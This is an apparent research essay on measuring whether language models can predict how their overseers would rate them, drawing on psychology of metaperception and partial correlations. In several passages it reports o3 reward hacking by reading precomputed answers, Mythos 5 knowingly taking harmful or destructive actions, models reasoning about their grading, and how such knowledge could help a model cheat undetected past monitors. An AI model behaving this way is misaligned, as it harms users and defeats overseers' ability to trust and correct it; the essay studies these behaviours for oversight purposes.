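# Whether AI self-reports reflect knowledge of how overseers would judge the model

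## The question and the three ratings it needs

A large language model is a program that has learned to write text from a vast body of existing text, and that its developer has then trained further to behave as an assistant. It can fluently answer questions about itself. Suppose a developer has built one that reads, edits and deletes files on people's computers, and asks it what sort of worker it is. The model answers, "I am careful with users' files." Staff at the company who have been reading its transcripts, the written records of what it did in each session, agree.

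The model's description of itself could match the staff's verdict for three reasons. The model may know how its developer sees it, with a fair idea of what the staff look for (a backup before a deletion, a question before anything irreversible) and of how its own sessions would strike them. The model and the staff may also have reached the same view separately, the model by judging its own habits and the staff by judging the transcripts, and they agree because the model really is careful. Or the model may not have judged its behavior at all. If training taught it that good assistants describe themselves as careful, it would give the same answer even after wiping a disk.

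That last possibility is more plausible than it sounds. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, a research report on whether models know what they know, raises the same worry. When a model states how confident it is, it may simply be producing the answer that its training made likely or desirable, without using any internal signal. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how models described themselves with how human raters judged their answers. The models' self-descriptions were a poor guide to the raters' judgments of guardedness, roughly a readiness to refuse doubtful requests and play safe. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters put it well above average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but the raters put it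 slightly above. Contreras suggests that the later stages of training reward caution so much that models describe themselves as careful however cautious they are. That is only a hypothesis, and it fits Opus 4.6 rather badly.

### Three ratings, and the behaviour itself

To choose among these explanations, a developer needs three ratings for each behaviour. The self-rating is the model's answer to "how would you rate yourself on this?" The predicted rating is its answer to "how would your overseer rate you on this?", where the overseer is whoever evaluates the model's behaviour and has the authority to correct it. The actual rating is the one the overseer gives. Psychologists call a predicted rating a metaperception, which *Glossary* (Kenny, 2024) defines as the perception someone has of another person's impression.

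In the story about the files, the developer has a self-rating and an actual rating, but nobody asked the model what the staff thought. An invented example shows why that third rating matters. Two models, A and B, rate themselves from 1 to 5 on four statements. They give the same self-ratings and get the same marks from the staff, but they make different predictions of those marks.

| Statement | Self-rating (A and B) | Actual rating (A and B) | A's predicted rating | B's predicted rating |
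|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care with users' files | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps answers short | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Admits mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tests code before handing it over | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A developer who collects only self-ratings and actual ratings cannot tell these models apart, even though A knows that the staff find it long-winded and disagrees with them, while B has no idea. On the files, both models correctly predict a 5, so the statement that started the inquiry does not help settle it.

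The self-rating is needed to tell whether a model's accurate predictions reflect knowledge of the staff. If model C happens to see itself exactly as the staff see it, it can get every prediction right by repeating its self-ratings, even if it knows nothing about the staff. The staff's actual ratings are needed too. With only self-ratings and predicted ratings, a developer can learn whether a model expects its overseer to disagree with it, but can't check whether that expectation is correct. With all three ratings, a developer can work out agreement, assumed similarity, accuracy and insight, which is the part of a model's accuracy that its self-rating does not explain.

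The three ratings are all opinions, though, and overseers miss things. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, compares two ways of finding runs in which a model cheated on its tasks: inspecting suspiciously high scores and having another language model read the transcripts. In one batch of runs, both methods found the same two cases. Only the model reading transcripts found two others, and only the inspection of high scores found one more.

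So a developer also wants a fourth quantity, the behaviour itself, usually measured as a rate that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For the files, a developer would run the model on tasks in which a careless agent destroys something, and count how often the model does so. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own testing, reports failure rates on a test of this kind of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measures sycophancy as the share of cases in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user pushes back.

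Counts can also mislead. Contreras counted words and disclaimers in the models' answers, which worked tolerably well, but a count of phrases typical of refusals did not. Models that used more of those phrases tended to strike human raters as less guarded, and Contreras did not interpret that count. Choosing what to count still takes judgment, but that judgment is about the test and is made before anyone knows how a particular model will do.

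A model can predict that its overseers would disapprove of an action and take it anyway. METR watched OpenAI's o3 cheat at a programming task by finding the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed. When METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10, though on some other tasks it reliably thought its cheating was what the user wanted. The question was about the user's intention rather than METR's judgement, but it is close to asking for a predicted rating. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 agreed that attacking a target would be harmful and then went ahead with the attack, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A predicted rating may therefore be excellent evidence of what a model knows but very poor evidence of what it will do.

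### Who the overseer is

Overseers may be staff at the developer who read transcripts, people the developer pays to rate answers, or LLM judges, which are language models that rate another model's output for the developer. Overseers have authority because developers use their ratings in training, so a low rating can change how the next version behaves.

METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts from one set of tasks, flag anything that looked like cheating and estimate how likely it was that the cheating was intentional. This raised many false alarms, so METR's staff then read the flagged runs themselves. Strictly speaking, METR does not oversee o3, since only OpenAI can retrain it. Researchers outside the companies nearly always lack this authority, so their raters stand in for the people who have it.

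Contreras recruited 151 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, at $2.50 a session. They gave 906 ratings covering 300 samples of the models' writing. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 samples, and no judge rated a model from its own developer. LLM judges do much of this work because human raters are slow and cost money, so it matters whether the judges' ratings resemble people's.

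### How a model fills in a questionnaire

Contreras gave the model the questionnaire as a text prompt with two parts. In the system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, Contreras told the model that it would read a statement, that there were no correct or incorrect answers, and that it should reply with a whole number from 1 to 5 in a format a program could read. In the user's message, Contreras gave the statement, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and asked how well it described the model's typical behaviour, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

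One reply is not enough, because a model seldom answers the same way every time. It picks each piece of text at random, with some options likelier than others, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favors the likelier ones. Contreras set the temperature to 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and put every statement to every model 30 times, each in a fresh conversation so that no answer could influence the next. The average of the 30 replies became the model's rating. Seven of the 25 models expose their probabilities, so Contreras could calculate their expected answers exactly. These matched the averages almost perfectly.

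For about half of the statements, agreeing meant having less of the trait, and Contreras reversed those scores afterwards by subtracting them from 6. Otherwise, a model that agrees with everything would seem to have every trait. The statements describe habits rather than feelings. They avoid "always" and "never", since absolutes get the same answer from everybody, and they don't ask a model to admit doing something "unnecessarily", which models uniformly deny. By these rules, "I am careful with users' files" is a bad item because it is hard to imagine an assistant disagreeing with it. "I tend to delete files I judge redundant without checking with the user" would be more informative.

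Self-ratings depend on the form of the question, even when it is well worded. Contreras also wrote items that described a scenario and asked the model which of four responses it would most likely give. On the same topics, the 25 models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on plain statements. A developer who wants to compare a self-rating with a predicted rating should therefore ask for both in the same form.

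To get the predicted rating, researchers can ask the model how the overseer would answer, using the same statement, scale and 30 repeats. Contreras did not ask the models this question. Blandfort and Pawar asked for predictions of how often the model would do something, but not of what anyone would think of that behaviour.

### What a correlation is

With ratings on many statements, the usual way to compare two sets is a correlation, which Kenny describes as a measure of linear association running from 1 to −1. At 1, whenever one rating goes up the other goes up in step. At −1 one rises as the other falls, and at 0 knowing one is no help in guessing the other along a straight line. For two lists of ratings $x$ and $y$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the formula is

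$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The top line does the work. For each statement, take how far each rating lies above or below its own average, multiply the two distances, and add up the results. In the invented table the self-ratings are 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the actual ratings 5, 2, 4 and 5. Both average 4. The distances are 1, 0, 0, −1 and 1, −2, 0, 1, the products are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and they sum to zero. So the correlation between self-rating and actual rating is 0, despite the perfect match on files. A's predictions correlate with the actual ratings at 1 and B's at 0. (Four statements are far too few for a real study, where chance alone could produce any of these figures.)

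The formula ignores the general level of the ratings, so a model that rates itself one point too high on everything still gets a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore report self-flattery separately. For harmful behaviours, models rated their own frequency 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general, on a scale where 1 means always. The correlation is also undefined when a model's ratings are all identical, and Blandfort and Pawar score these cases as zero. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B was asked how often it would cave in to a user on each of a range of school and university subjects, it answered 0% for all of them.

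Self-ratings can be compared with other measures across models or across one model's behaviours. Contreras compared 25 models, testing, for example, whether those that call themselves guarded are the ones people find guarded. Averaged over five traits, self-ratings correlated with human ratings at .09, while human raters and LLM judges correlated at .51. Blandfort and Pawar took one model at a time and compared its answers across many situations. Given only a description of each situation, models predicted their own behaviour at +0.04 on average. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) covers both kinds of comparison. Within single models, the relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits a higher self-rating generally went with less of the behaviour. The question about the files concerns one model, so the comparison across that model's behaviours fits it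 better.

### Why developers want to know

This question matters mainly because developers can't test everything, though they do test a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes trials in realistic browsing and office settings that check for destructive actions such as data loss. But Blandfort and Pawar point out that evaluations cover a small fraction of what a model will meet in use, and that long tasks with tools and several parties are expensive to construct and hard to measure faithfully. Where tests are missing, asking the model is the obvious thing to try. Developers already ask their models questions of this general kind. For example, Anthropic has collected Claude Opus 5's ratings of its own sentiment in automated interviews.

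A correlation of +0.04 is discouraging for learning about behaviour this way. Models might still be able to foresee verdicts if they have a good grasp of their overseer's standard, the rule or taste by which the overseer turns behaviour into a rating. There are signs that some models do. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internal workings indicates it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model reasoning in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded.

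A model that can predict when its overseer would judge it badly is useful to the overseer if it says so. The essay *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* considers AIs that are less confident of their own future bad behaviour than their human overseers are. Such AIs may be harder to catch, because overseers cannot use the AIs' self-knowledge to monitor them. The essay's very quick guess is that about 4.5% of misaligned AIs would be like this, so the author expects most misaligned AIs to know that they are misaligned.

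Knowing how overseers would judge it can also help a model cheat undetected. METR warns that if developers use a monitor to catch cheating and penalise the model for it, they also reward cheating that the monitor misses, and a model that can tell what its overseer would object to is better placed to find such cheating. o3 at least disclosed this knowledge when it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Had it foreseen the same verdict but answered "yes", its reply would have looked the same as that of a model that didn't know what the user wanted.

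## Agreement, assumed similarity, accuracy and insight

Agreement, assumed similarity and accuracy each compare two of the three ratings. Agreement compares the self-rating with the actual rating, which shows whether the model rates itself as its overseer does. Assumed similarity compares the predicted rating with the self-rating, which shows whether the model expects its overseer to rate it as it rates itself. Accuracy compares the predicted rating with the actual rating, so a developer can use it to check whether the model's expectation is right.

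Testing for insight requires the model's self-ratings, its predictions of the overseer's ratings, and the overseer's actual ratings. Suppose a model gives itself the same rating on two behaviours, but its overseer rates one of them much lower. A model with insight predicts this difference, and it can't have based that prediction on its self-ratings, because they are identical.

The scheme comes from research on marriage. In *Interpersonal Perception* (1966), the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing and his colleagues H. Phillipson and A. R. Lee set out a questionnaire for couples and compared disturbed marriages with undisturbed ones. *Intersubjectivity*, a paper on how people's perspectives relate to each other, credits them with asking whether two people are aware of agreeing or disagreeing, as well as whether they agree.

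Cooper (2005), in *The Inter-Experiential Field*, gives an example of someone misjudging how another person sees her. Jackie, who is out of work, is on the verge of a relationship with Jill, an older businesswoman. Jackie thinks of herself as a non-achiever, assumes that Jill sees her that way too, and keeps putting off a phone call. Jill sees a confident, laid-back woman who doesn't seem interested. Jackie's prediction matches her view of herself but not Jill's view of her.

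Kenny (2021) explains Laing's notation, which makes these comparisons exact. Here M is the model, O is the overseer, and the brackets contain what is being judged. M(M) is the model's view of itself, O(M) is the overseer's view of the model, and M(O(M)) is the model's view of the overseer's view of the model, which is the predicted rating.

| Relation | Ratings compared | In Laing's notation | Kenny's term |
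|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Self-rating and actual rating | M(M) = O(M) | Self–other agreement |
| Assumed similarity | Predicted rating and self-rating | M(O(M)) = M(M) | Assumed understanding |
| Accuracy | Predicted rating and actual rating | M(O(M)) = O(M) | Meta-accuracy |
| Insight | Predicted rating and actual rating, among behaviours with the same self-rating | None | None |

The equals signs mark an ideal, and in practice researchers measure how near the ratings come to it.

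Kenny uses "assumed similarity" differently from the second row, to mean the belief that another person resembles oneself, as when a careful man assumes his colleagues are careful too. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954) used the phrase decades ago. Kenny's glossary has no entry for insight. Psychologists call it meta-insight, the term that begins the title of a 2011 paper by Erika Carlson, Simine Vazire and R. M. Furr.

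### Two models with the same self-ratings

Models D and E are also invented. Like A and B, they give themselves identical ratings and get identical marks from the staff, this time on six behaviours and a scale from 1 to 7. D predicts that the staff's marks will exactly match its own ratings.

| Behaviour | Self-rating (D and E) | Actual rating (D and E) | D's predicted rating | E's predicted rating |
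|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before deleting files | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keeps answers short | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Says when it is unsure | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Follows formatting instructions | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tests code before handing it over | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Reports its own mistakes | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Both models have the same agreement with the staff, since agreement doesn't involve predictions. The correlation between self-ratings and actual ratings is .62, but the two ratings are 1.67 points apart on average, which is a lot on this scale. The correlation also depends on a single item, because the models rated themselves 6 on the other five. On that item, saying when they are unsure, they rated themselves 5, and the staff also gave their lowest rating.

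*Self-Other Rating Agreement in Leadership* (2010), a review of studies comparing leaders' self-ratings with other people's ratings of them, found that researchers had measured agreement in different ways, which led to different findings. An AI developer who reports agreement should therefore say how it was measured, and preferably give both the correlation and the average gap between the two sets of ratings.

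The models differ on everything that involves predictions:

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | .62 | .62 |
| Assumed similarity | 1.00 | .53 |
| Accuracy | .62 | .97 |
| Accuracy among the five behaviours self-rated 6 | None: all five predictions are 6 | .96 |

D's accuracy of .62 is the figure most likely to mislead. D's predictions correlate fairly well with the staff's marks, even though they only repeat its self-ratings. When predictions are copies of self-ratings, accuracy equals agreement, so a model that happens to see itself somewhat as its overseers do will be somewhat accurate without making any separate judgment about how they see it.

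Both models gave themselves a 6 on five behaviours, which allows a test for insight. The staff rated these behaviours 6, 3, 6, 5 and 3. The self-ratings alone can't distinguish the five, and D's predictions don't either. E predicts 6, 3, 6, 5 and 4, so it identifies the two behaviours the staff dislike and is one point out on one of them. Real questionnaires rarely produce a group of equal self-ratings like this, so researchers usually make the same comparison with a partial correlation, which adjusts for the self-rating.

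E's insight shows only that its predictions have some source besides its self-ratings. E may have a good idea of what these particular staff look for, or it may have generic knowledge that people find AI assistants wordy and overconfident, which would reveal little about E.

E also slightly overestimates the marks staff will give it. Their marks total 10 points less than its self-ratings, and E predicted a gap of 8. It expected a 3 for saying when it is unsure and got a 2, and expected a 4 for reporting its mistakes and got a 3. The correlation of .97 hardly reflects this, because correlations ignore the general level of the ratings.

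### A model that agrees with its overseer on everything

A third model, F, rates itself 6, 3, 2, 6, 5 and 3. The staff give it the same marks, and F predicts that they will, so agreement, assumed similarity and accuracy are all 1. As before, one can look for insight by comparing behaviours with equal self-ratings, which here are the two rated 6 and the two rated 3. But the staff also gave equal marks within each pair, so there is no difference for F to predict.

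F may know the staff's opinion of it in detail or, like the earlier model C, may only be repeating its self-ratings. No statistic computed from these eighteen numbers can distinguish these possibilities, so recording F's insight as zero would be a mistake. To learn more, a developer would have to find behaviours on which F and the staff disagree, or change something so that they do.

Unfortunately, F is roughly the model that developers are trying to build, and training may produce such models for a reason that has an old parallel in sociology. In 1902, Charles Cooley described the "looking-glass self", in which people form their view of themselves by imagining how they appear to others. In *Do People Know How Others View Them?* (1993), the psychologists David Kenny and Bella DePaulo argue that adults mostly start from their self-view and infer from it how others see them, but they suspect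 that Cooley's order fits children better.

A language model may be more like the child. If its developer trains it on overseers' ratings, its self-description may come from the overseers' opinions. F's self-ratings would then contain real knowledge of the overseers, and a test that controls for the self-ratings would exclude that knowledge. A model that shows insight therefore has some knowledge that its self-ratings lack, but it may know a good deal about how overseers would judge it without showing any insight on the test.

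Psychologists have seldom had to worry about full agreement, because people don't agree with each other that much. Kenny (2021) puts the typical correlation between a person's self-rating and one other person's rating at about .20. In one of the studies behind that figure, the correlation was only .20 even though the raters were friends and acquaintances who had known the person for 18 years on average. Kenny and Tessa West combined 24 studies, covering 2,992 people, and found a correlation of .21. Kenny's simplest explanation for the agreement that does exist is that both parties have seen the same behaviour, which applies to models as well.

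### People mostly start from their own view

People's guesses about what others think of them look much like D's. Kenny and DePaulo reviewed eight studies with a total of 569 undergraduates. In one, members of five fraternities and sororities ranked each other on humour, intelligence and other traits, then estimated the rankings they would receive. In another, strangers went on mock dates, imagining they were in a restaurant. In a third, 48 students took turns as applicants and interviewers for a job as a resident adviser.

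Each student interacted with several others, which allowed a more careful test than a single pair would. If Jack correctly guesses that Jill likes him, it may be because Jill likes everybody, or because Jack assumes everybody likes him. Kenny and DePaulo separated these possibilities with the social relations model, which splits a judgment into parts. Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, gives the example of Dave, a fan who thinks Beyoncé is talented. His opinion combines how talented he finds singers in general, how talented fans in general find Beyoncé, and something specific to Dave and Beyoncé.

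On average, the students' self-ratings correlated at .87 with how they thought others generally saw them. (Kenny and DePaulo corrected these figures for measurement error, which makes them larger than ordinary correlations.) The students' predictions of others' views were much less accurate. For personality traits, how students thought people generally saw them correlated at .51 with how people generally did. Their predictions of which particular people would rate them especially high or low correlated at .13 with the actual ratings. For liking, the two correlations were .47 and .18.

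In the interview study, three people judged the applicants in person. Even so, the applicants' predictions of how the interviewers rated their traits correlated at .99 with their self-ratings and at .22 with the interviewers' general view of them.

Kenny and DePaulo conclude that people work out how others see them mainly from how they see themselves, and pay little attention to how others react. Students' predictions of how their partners saw them barely varied from one partner to the next. Students high in social anxiety tended to expect to make a poor impression, and others did rate them lower in the two studies that could check this, with a correlation of −.32 in both. An anxious student could therefore be right about other people's opinions without paying attention to their reactions.

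This is strong evidence of assumed similarity, but it doesn't rule out insight. The .87 compares people with other people, so it shows that students who rated themselves highly expected high ratings from others. It doesn't show whether a given student could tell which of his own traits others would mark down. The six-row table matches this second comparison, across one person's traits.

Kenny and DePaulo also describe evidence that people can separate how they see themselves from how they think others see them. In a 1975 experiment, women who received feedback on their performance in front of an observer expected it to change the observer's opinion of them, though it didn't change their opinion of themselves. Partly for this reason, Kenny and DePaulo slightly favor the idea that people watch their own behavior and infer directly from it how others see them. None of the eight studies could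 settle the question, since none measured how people behaved or manipulated the feedback they got.

Kenny (2021) summarized the research again and put accuracy about particular people's trait ratings at .41, far above the 1993 figure of .13. I would give the .41 only a little weight, because the same summary later gives it as the average for the *general* kind of accuracy.

Carlson, Vazire and Furr examined this question directly in 2011 and found that people have some insight into how others see them beyond how they see themselves. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, a study of burnout and well-being at work, describes later findings as consistent with this. Insight tends to be stronger for traits that others can observe, such as extraversion, than for hidden ones such as neuroticism. If models are similar, they should have more insight into how overseers judge the length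 of their answers than into how overseers judge their effort.

Narcissists are a human version of E. *You Probably Think This Paper's About You* (Carlson, Vazire and Oltmanns, 2011) studied them among new acquaintances, people close to them and coworkers. The narcissists thought very well of themselves but understood that others saw them less positively.

### People who did something wrong

The study closest to a developer's worry is Lees, Young and Waytz (2022), *Morally questionable actors' meta-perceptions are accurate but overly positive*, which asked people to write a few sentences about a time they did something bad for a good reason. One had called in sick to go on a child's field trip, and another had put fake references on job applications. The writers rated their own motives, such as compassion, anger and self-interest, from 1 to 7, and predicted how the average reader would rate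 them. Other people then read the stories and rated the writers' motives.

The comparison is across each writer's ratings, as in the six-row table. Lees and colleagues report slopes instead of correlations. An accuracy of .41 means that where readers' ratings were one point higher, writers' predictions were .41 points higher on average. Insight is the slope that remained when they estimated it again, controlling for the writers' own view of their motives.

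| Study | Stories | Readers | Accuracy | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 318 | .41 | .04 |
| 2 | 13 | 121 | .42 | .03 |
| 3 | 13 | 230 | .32 | .02 |
| 4 | 122 | 256 | .25 | .09 |

In the first three studies, nearly all the accuracy disappears once the writers' own view is accounted for, and in Study 3 the remaining insight is not statistically significant. These studies are also not fully independent, because all three used the same 13 stories, and so the same 13 people's predictions, with new readers each time. Study 4 is a better test because it had 122 writers and asked 27 questions instead of six, including whether the act was wrong and how much harm it did. About a third of the accuracy remained in that study, which is a small amount of insight, but the evidence for it is fairly solid.

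Some of the writers' accuracy also came from generic knowledge of how people who do such things come across.

In Study 4 the writers overestimated how far readers would credit them with good motives and underestimated how wrong readers would find the act. Their largest error was about harm. They weren't simply projecting, since their predictions were less favourable than their self-ratings, but the predictions were still more favourable than the readers' ratings. E makes the same mistake on two behaviours. This mistake would be dangerous in a model that can delete files, because the model could know exactly which of its actions the staff disliked most and still underestimate how much they disliked them.

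These results may not carry straight over to models, for two reasons. First, the writers chose what to tell, whereas a transcript records everything the model did. Second, the readers were strangers with no stake in the behaviour. Lees and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for its victims, and an overseer whose files a model has deleted is more like a victim than a stranger.

### Predicting the boss

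Bosses and coaches have power over the people they judge, unlike strangers who read an anonymous story. Kenny and DePaulo cite a 1981 study of high school football players whose self-ratings on vague qualities such as "mental toughness" had almost no correlation with their coaches' ratings. This low agreement alone doesn't show whether the players knew what their coaches thought.

Some employers use 360-degree feedback, in which a manager and the manager's boss, peers and staff all fill in the same questionnaire about the manager. *Don't give up on the self too quickly*, a commentary on the practice, recommends that managers then take the survey again and predict, as accurately as they can, how a chosen group or person rated them. A developer would ask a model to do almost exactly this.

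In *Leader Self-Awareness*, Sturm, Taylor and colleagues (2014) had 194 leaders rate their own leadership, collected ratings from the leaders' bosses, and then asked the leaders to predict those ratings. Compared with men, women underestimated their bosses' ratings. Neither the boss's gender nor feedback made a difference to this. The researchers asked 76 other women leaders to explain the result, and their suggestions included a lack of self-confidence and learned gender roles, though these are opinions, not measured causes.

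Errors of level can go either way. Lees and colleagues' writers expected too much of their readers, while these women expected too little of their bosses. Kenny's later summary reports that people make both errors, overestimating how well others think of their traits and underestimating how much others like them. An error of level doesn't always mean a lack of insight. A leader could expect one point too few on every question and still know exactly which of her strengths her boss values. If a model always expects harsher marks than it gets, its developer should check whether its predictions follow the same pattern as the marks before deciding that it doesn't know its overseer.

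There is little workplace evidence on whether knowing how one is judged is useful. The same commentary describes a 2012 study by Taylor, Wang and Zhan, which compared two measures of leaders' self-awareness. One was how closely leaders' self-ratings matched other people's ratings of them, and the other was how closely their predictions of those ratings did. The second measure was more closely related to performance. The raters included the leaders' direct reports, who have no authority over them, so the result is more about knowing others' opinions in general than knowing an overseer's.

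The comparison is still informative about insight. If every leader had repeated the self-rating, as D does, the two measures would have been identical and neither could have outperformed the other. The leaders' predictions presumably contained something that their self-ratings lacked, although one study can't show that this made them better at their jobs.

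## Separating prediction from resemblance with statistics

Model E showed insight on the five behaviours it had rated 6. A partial correlation extends that comparison to every statement by first subtracting what can be predicted from the self-rating.

### Taking the self-rating out

Let $S$ be the self-rating, $P$ the predicted rating and $O$ the actual rating. The correlation between predictions and self-ratings, $r_{PS}$, is assumed similarity, $r_{SO}$ is agreement and $r_{PO}$ is accuracy.

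Start by standardising each set of ratings: subtract its average and divide by its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The best straight-line guess at $P$ from $S$ is then $r_{PS}S$, and the best guess at $O$ from $S$ is $r_{SO}S$. Subtracting these guesses leaves the parts of $P$ and $O$ that the self-rating can't explain:

$$P' = P - r_{PS}S, \qquad O' = O - r_{SO}S$$

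If a model only projects its self-view onto its overseer, $P'$ is noise and has nothing to do with $O'$. If the model knows something more, the two go together. Multiplying them out and averaging gives $r_{PO} - r_{PS}r_{SO}$, while their variances are $1 - r_{PS}^2$ and $1 - r_{SO}^2$. Their correlation is therefore

$$r_{PO\cdot S} = \frac{r_{PO} - r_{PS}\,r_{SO}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PS}^2)(1-r_{SO}^2)}}$$

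The product $r_{PS}r_{SO}$ is the accuracy a model would reach by projection alone. If assumed similarity ($r_{PS}$) is 0.8 and agreement ($r_{SO}$) is 0.5, projection yields an accuracy of 0.4, and only accuracy above that counts as insight.

Researchers often run a regression instead, fitting $P = a + b\,O + c\,S$ and checking whether $b$ differs from zero. With standardised ratings, $b = (r_{PO} - r_{PS}r_{SO})/(1 - r_{SO}^2)$. This has the same numerator as the partial correlation, so $b$ is zero exactly when the partial correlation is zero.

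| Accuracy | Slope on actual rating ($b$) | Slope on self-rating ($c$) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Assumed similarity is 0.8 in every row, so a model can project heavily and still have a good deal of insight. Yuan, Morgeson and Wang make this point about bosses and their employees in *I Know How I Feel but Do I Know How You Feel?* Projection and accuracy are distinct processes that don't necessarily trade off, and someone who doesn't project may still predict inaccurately.

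The weaker a model's insight, the more data a developer needs to detect it. For an 80% chance of detection, a partial correlation of 0.58 requires about 22 statements, and one of 0.19 requires about 210.

### False insight from noisy self-ratings

The formula treats $S$ as the model's self-view, but $S$ is a noisy measurement of that view. Subtracting $S$ therefore leaves some of the self-view in both $P'$ and $O'$, which makes them correlate.

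Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream. On hot days people buy more of it, and more people drown in swimming pools. Over 120 simulated days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature lowered the correlation to −0.02. But when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation was still 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious partial correlation in 92% of the runs.

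The same thing can happen to a model with no insight at all. Let $T$ be its true self-view, meaning the average answer it would give over endless repeats and every fair wording of the question. Suppose its predictions come only from $T$ and correlate with it at 0.8, and that $T$ correlates with the overseer's ratings at 0.5. Accuracy is then 0.4, all of it from projection. Now measure the self-view with a reliability of 0.7. Each correlation involving it shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.84, so the developer observes $r_{PS} = 0.67$ and $r_{SO} = 0.42$, while accuracy stays at 0.4:

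$$\frac{0.4 - 0.67 \times 0.42}{\sqrt{(1-0.67^2)(1-0.42^2)}} \approx 0.18$$

The developer would report nearly as much insight as in the middle row of the table, and none of it would be real.

Collecting more data makes this error more likely. In an ordinary study, chance produces false findings about 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Here the error is systematic, so the rate rises with the sample size. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with a reliability of 0.4, the rate of false findings is 19% for 300 observations with true correlations of 0.4, and 76% for 30,000 observations, even with true correlations of only 0.2. In the invented case above, a study of 125 statements would falsely report insight about half the time, and a study of 500 would almost always do so. Since asking a model another thousand questions costs very little, developers are more exposed to this error than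 psychologists are.

Noise in $P$ or $O$ does less harm than noise in $S$. If $S$ is not noisy, projection alone still gives a partial correlation of zero, and real insight only looks smaller than it is. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, a Chinese study of social media users, shows this shrinkage. Users' predictions of how extraverted they would seem correlated at 0.17 with single readers' ratings and at 0.29 with the average of several readers' ratings.

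A developer can work out how much noise in the self-ratings would be needed to explain a result away. Insight falls to zero when the reliability of $S$ equals

$$\frac{r_{PS}\,r_{SO}}{r_{PO}}$$

For the middle row of the table this is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so if the self-ratings are no more reliable than that, noise in them can explain the 0.19. For the last row it is 0.57, but the reliability can't be that low, because anything below 0.64 would imply a correlation above 1 between predictions and the true self-view. Noise in the self-ratings therefore can't fully explain the 0.58.

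The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from the confession study by Lees and colleagues, whose first experiment found an insight slope of 0.04 and a slope of 0.79 on the writers' own view. If their standardised figures are taken at face value, self-ratings with a reliability of about 0.9 would produce that 0.04 without any insight. Westfall and Yarkoni put the reliability of a single psychological question at around 0.4, so the 0.04 is probably an artefact. The fourth experiment's larger slope of 0.09 rests on the same kind of self-rating and deserves some suspicion too.

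### What to do about the noise

The cheapest remedy is to ask again. If one reply has a reliability of $\alpha$, the average of $k$ replies has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

This rises from 0.7 to 0.90 with four replies and to 0.99 with thirty. The false insight in the example falls from 0.18 to 0.07 with four replies and to 0.01 with thirty.

Repeats only remove the randomness in the model's replies, though. Thirty answers to one statement precisely measure how the model responds to that wording, but it might respond differently to another. More repeats would not have exposed the mismatch Contreras found between scenario questions and plain statements, so a developer also needs several statements for each trait. By the same formula, six statements with a reliability of 0.4 each have a combined reliability of 0.8. Psychologists conventionally accept that level, but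 it would still leave a false insight of 0.13 in the example.

A latent-variable model goes further by estimating the noise and allowing for it. It treats the answers to six statements as separate measures of one unobserved quantity, instead of averaging them into a score. Each trait has three such quantities, one each for $S$, $P$ and $O$. The model uses how closely the six answers agree to estimate how noisy each one is, then estimates the correlations between the unobserved quantities. If the same statement supplies both a self-rating and a prediction, the researcher should also let the errors in those two answers correlate, since an oddly worded statement will distort both.

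Westfall and Yarkoni tested what difference this makes on 604 adults who had filled in two rival personality questionnaires and reported how often they did things like play chess or yell at strangers. The questionnaires are supposed to measure the same thing when they score extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. For these traits, ordinary regression made each questionnaire seem to add something the other lacked in predicting many of the behaviours. With latent-variable models, this almost never happened. The latent-variable models still found separate contributions where the questionnaires are supposed to differ, as they do on emotionality, so the correction doesn't simply remove every effect.

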